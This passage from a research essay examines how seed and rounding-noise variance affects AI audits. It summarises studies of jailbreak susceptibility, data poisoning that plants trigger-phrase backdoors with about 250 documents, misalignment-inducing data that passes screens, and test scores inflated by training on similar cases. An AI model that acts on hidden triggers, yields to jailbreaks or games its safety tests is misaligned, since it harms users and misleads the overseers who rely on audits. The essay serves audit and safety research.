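Changing a single weight at the start reliably produced a barrier in a small image classifier. The same small changes had much less effect when made just 0.5% of the way through training. Halfway through, only a very large change, a tenth of the size of the starting weights, had any effect. Reordering the neurons of one model to match the other did not lower the barriers, which suggests that the models compute different things.

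Rounding noise can still matter after the first few steps. Kwok and colleagues altered the weights once, whereas rounding noise enters at every step. When Summers and Dinneen kept training runs identical for the first 50 of 500 passes and then let the noise vary, the final accuracy varied almost as much as when the noise varied from the start.

Fine-tuning is generally much more stable than training from scratch because it starts from weights that already hold a solution. But Kwok and colleagues found that, for some language models, more pre-training made fine-tuning less stable.

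### Language models trained more than once

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) presents a public set of repeated language-model training runs. It covers Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, with ten seeds for each size. The seeds changed the starting weights and the data order, so differences between the runs reflect more than rounding noise.

Accuracy was similar across seeds for nearly all models, but agreement on individual answers was only moderate. Van der Wal and colleagues measured this agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On two sets of science questions, kappa was about 0.5. If two models would agree on a quarter of the answers by chance, a kappa of 0.5 means they agreed on about 62%.

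In two of the 50 runs, both at the largest size, the loss spiked and accuracy fell well below that of the others. Statistics of the weights in their checkpoints departed from the usual pattern long before the scores fell. This early warning is a reason to keep a detailed record, although the researchers could reliably predict the final accuracy only after at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps.

Other experiments have produced conflicting results on how stable overall scores are. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the final loss of a model with 300 million weights had a standard deviation of only 0.008 across seeds. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that benchmark accuracy varied strongly among models with 1.3 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens, even when the data order was fixed. The limited number of questions in each benchmark may partly explain the difference.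 *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) found that image classifiers' scores on a test set varied from run to run, although their accuracy on the wider population of pictures hardly did.

Larger models trained from different random seeds may agree more with each other. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that models gave to each next token. Late in training, all but the smallest models slowly became more alike across seeds, and the larger ones did so faster. The models agreed more on common words than on rare ones.

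*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment closest to a safety audit. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it was trained to refuse. The researchers took 75 models with a billion weights each, pre-trained on 25 datasets with three seeds per dataset, and gave each model the same safety training twice, with a different seed each time. They sent each of the 150 resulting models 3,212 jailbreak prompts, 20 times per prompt, and calculated how closely each pair of models agreed on which prompts worked.

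| What two models had in common | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pre-training run | 0.984 |
| The same data, but different runs | 0.811 |
| Neither data nor run | 0.779 |

Training two models on the same data made them only slightly more alike in which attack worked best against them. The most effective of 91 attack templates was the same in 67% of cases for two models from one pre-training run, but in only 27% of cases for two models from separate runs on the same data.

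Chang and colleagues then repeated one pre-training run twice with the same seed, starting weights and data order, but with ordinary GPU arithmetic. In a short trial of such runs, the weights differed by a few parts in a million after the first step and by about 2% after 100 steps. The first full rerun ended with weights 94.4% as far from the original's as those of a run with a different seed. The two reruns used the same hardware and software, so they differed only because of rounding noise, yet their jailbreak results correlated at just 0.851.

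These results show that the objection holds for some properties but not others. The choice of dataset accounted for about half of the variation in how often jailbreaks succeeded, though the estimate ranges from 12% to 70%. A record of the training recipe can therefore support a claim that such models usually refuse harmful requests, but it is poor evidence that a particular model will withstand a particular attack.

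They also show why the kind of repetition matters. An auditor who follows the recipe loosely, as Google's team did with OLMo 3, and then attacks the copy would find some weaknesses that the original doesn't have and miss some that it does. If the replay is bitwise exact, every test result also applies to the original. The experiment covers only models of up to a billion weights, and nobody has made the same comparison with a large commercial model.

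### Changing one thing at a time

With exact replay, researchers can go back to a checkpoint, remove one document and train again with everything else the same. Any difference in the result must come from the removal. With ordinary arithmetic, the two models would differ even if nobody had removed anything, so researchers could not isolate the document's effect this way.

Chang and colleagues used nearly this design to test whether the starting weights or the data order determines which jailbreaks work. They trained one model with the starting weights of run 1 and the data order of run 2, and another with the reverse. Pairs that shared either factor correlated at 0.822, and pairs that shared neither at 0.823, so neither factor had a measurable effect by itself. But the arithmetic in their training runs was not exact, so rounding noise could have wiped out a small effect.

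A single exact comparison can still mislead. Suppose an investigator removes a document about poisons, repeats the run with everything else unchanged, and finds that the new model refuses a dangerous request that the old one answered. The removal caused the change, but removing a soup recipe would also have altered one update slightly, and that difference would have grown until the two models disagreed on many answers. One pair of runs therefore cannot show whether documents about poisons make dangerous answers more likely, which is what the investigator wants to know.

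The remedy is to run both versions many times with different seeds and compare the averages. If single runs vary with standard deviation σ, and there are n runs of each version, the difference between the averages has a standard error of

σ · √(2/n)

In Chang and colleagues' experiment, the standard deviation between runs (σ) was 3.44 percentage points for the share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded. With one run of each version, the difference between two versions has a standard error of 4.9 points, which is larger than most of the differences between datasets. When the researchers compared two datasets using one model from each, they got the order wrong 23.4% of the time. For the standard error to be half the size of the difference, a 3.5-point difference requires eight runs of each version, and a one-point difference requires 95. One pre-training run of this small model took about 745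 GPU-hours, so even the 3.5-point comparison would take about 12,000 GPU-hours.

Estimating how often rare failures occur also takes many runs. *An Empirical Study on Noisy Data and LLM Pretraining Loss Divergence* (2026) shows four runs that differed only in their seed. Two of them failed because the loss rose and stayed high. The study therefore used 20 runs for each setting and counted the failures. None of the 20 runs on clean data failed, but that would not be surprising even if the true failure rate were 10%. A developer would need about 300 runs without a bad model to show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of runs produce one.

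No developer will train a large commercial model 300 times. Researchers can use small models instead, or repeat only the last part of a large run from a saved checkpoint. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) resumed training a Pythia model of 6.9 billion weights from the halfway point with altered data, which they could do because its code, checkpoints and optimizer states were published. Repeating only part of a run takes much less compute, but it probably understates how much complete runs vary, since the most sensitive steps are already over. Exact arithmetic also helps, because anyone who finds an odd result in one of many runs can reproduce that run and study it.

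### Harmful data in a true record

The same experiments by Souly and colleagues show that a developer can declare every document truthfully and still not know that some are harmful. For their main tests, they trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and to behave normally otherwise.

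The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models saw over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the effect. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens for the model with 13 billion weights. In similar tests of fine-tuning, where the trigger made a model comply with harmful requests, the attack's success also depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data.

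The backdoor appeared with all three seeds tried in each setting. In this case the training data did predict a property of the model, whatever the starting weights and data order. An auditor would still have difficulty recognising the poisoned documents. If every document in the largest dataset were as long as the poisoned ones, the dataset would hold about 155 million documents. An auditor who read 10,000 of them at random would have a 1.6% chance of seeing a poisoned one, and would have to read nearly two million for a 95% chance.

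Verifying a model's training history does not make a hidden trigger easier to find. A complete audit of a run like Open-1B would confirm that the poisoned documents were used exactly as declared, and the model would pass the memorization test because it did learn from its declared data. Once somebody discovers the trigger, investigators can use the record to search the dataset for it, find out who supplied the documents and check whether other models were trained on them.

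Automatic screening can find crudely poisoned data, such as gibberish. But *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, October 2026) found that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

Known training choices can also predict good behaviour. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov et al., May 2026) describes Anthropic's experiments on older versions of its model Claude. After the researchers trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell almost to zero. Training on documents about the principles Claude should follow and on stories about well-behaved AI systems also helped. Training a model on cases that resembled the test improved its test score but not its results in separate audits.

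This is good evidence for Hubinger's approach, because a high score meant less when the model had been trained on similar cases. Only someone who knew the training data could tell whether it had. The evidence comes from one company's models and a few training methods, and the researchers still needed the separate audits to find out which methods had worked. But an auditor with a verified record could at least check whether the developer had trained the model on cases like those in its safety tests, and give the scores less weight if so.
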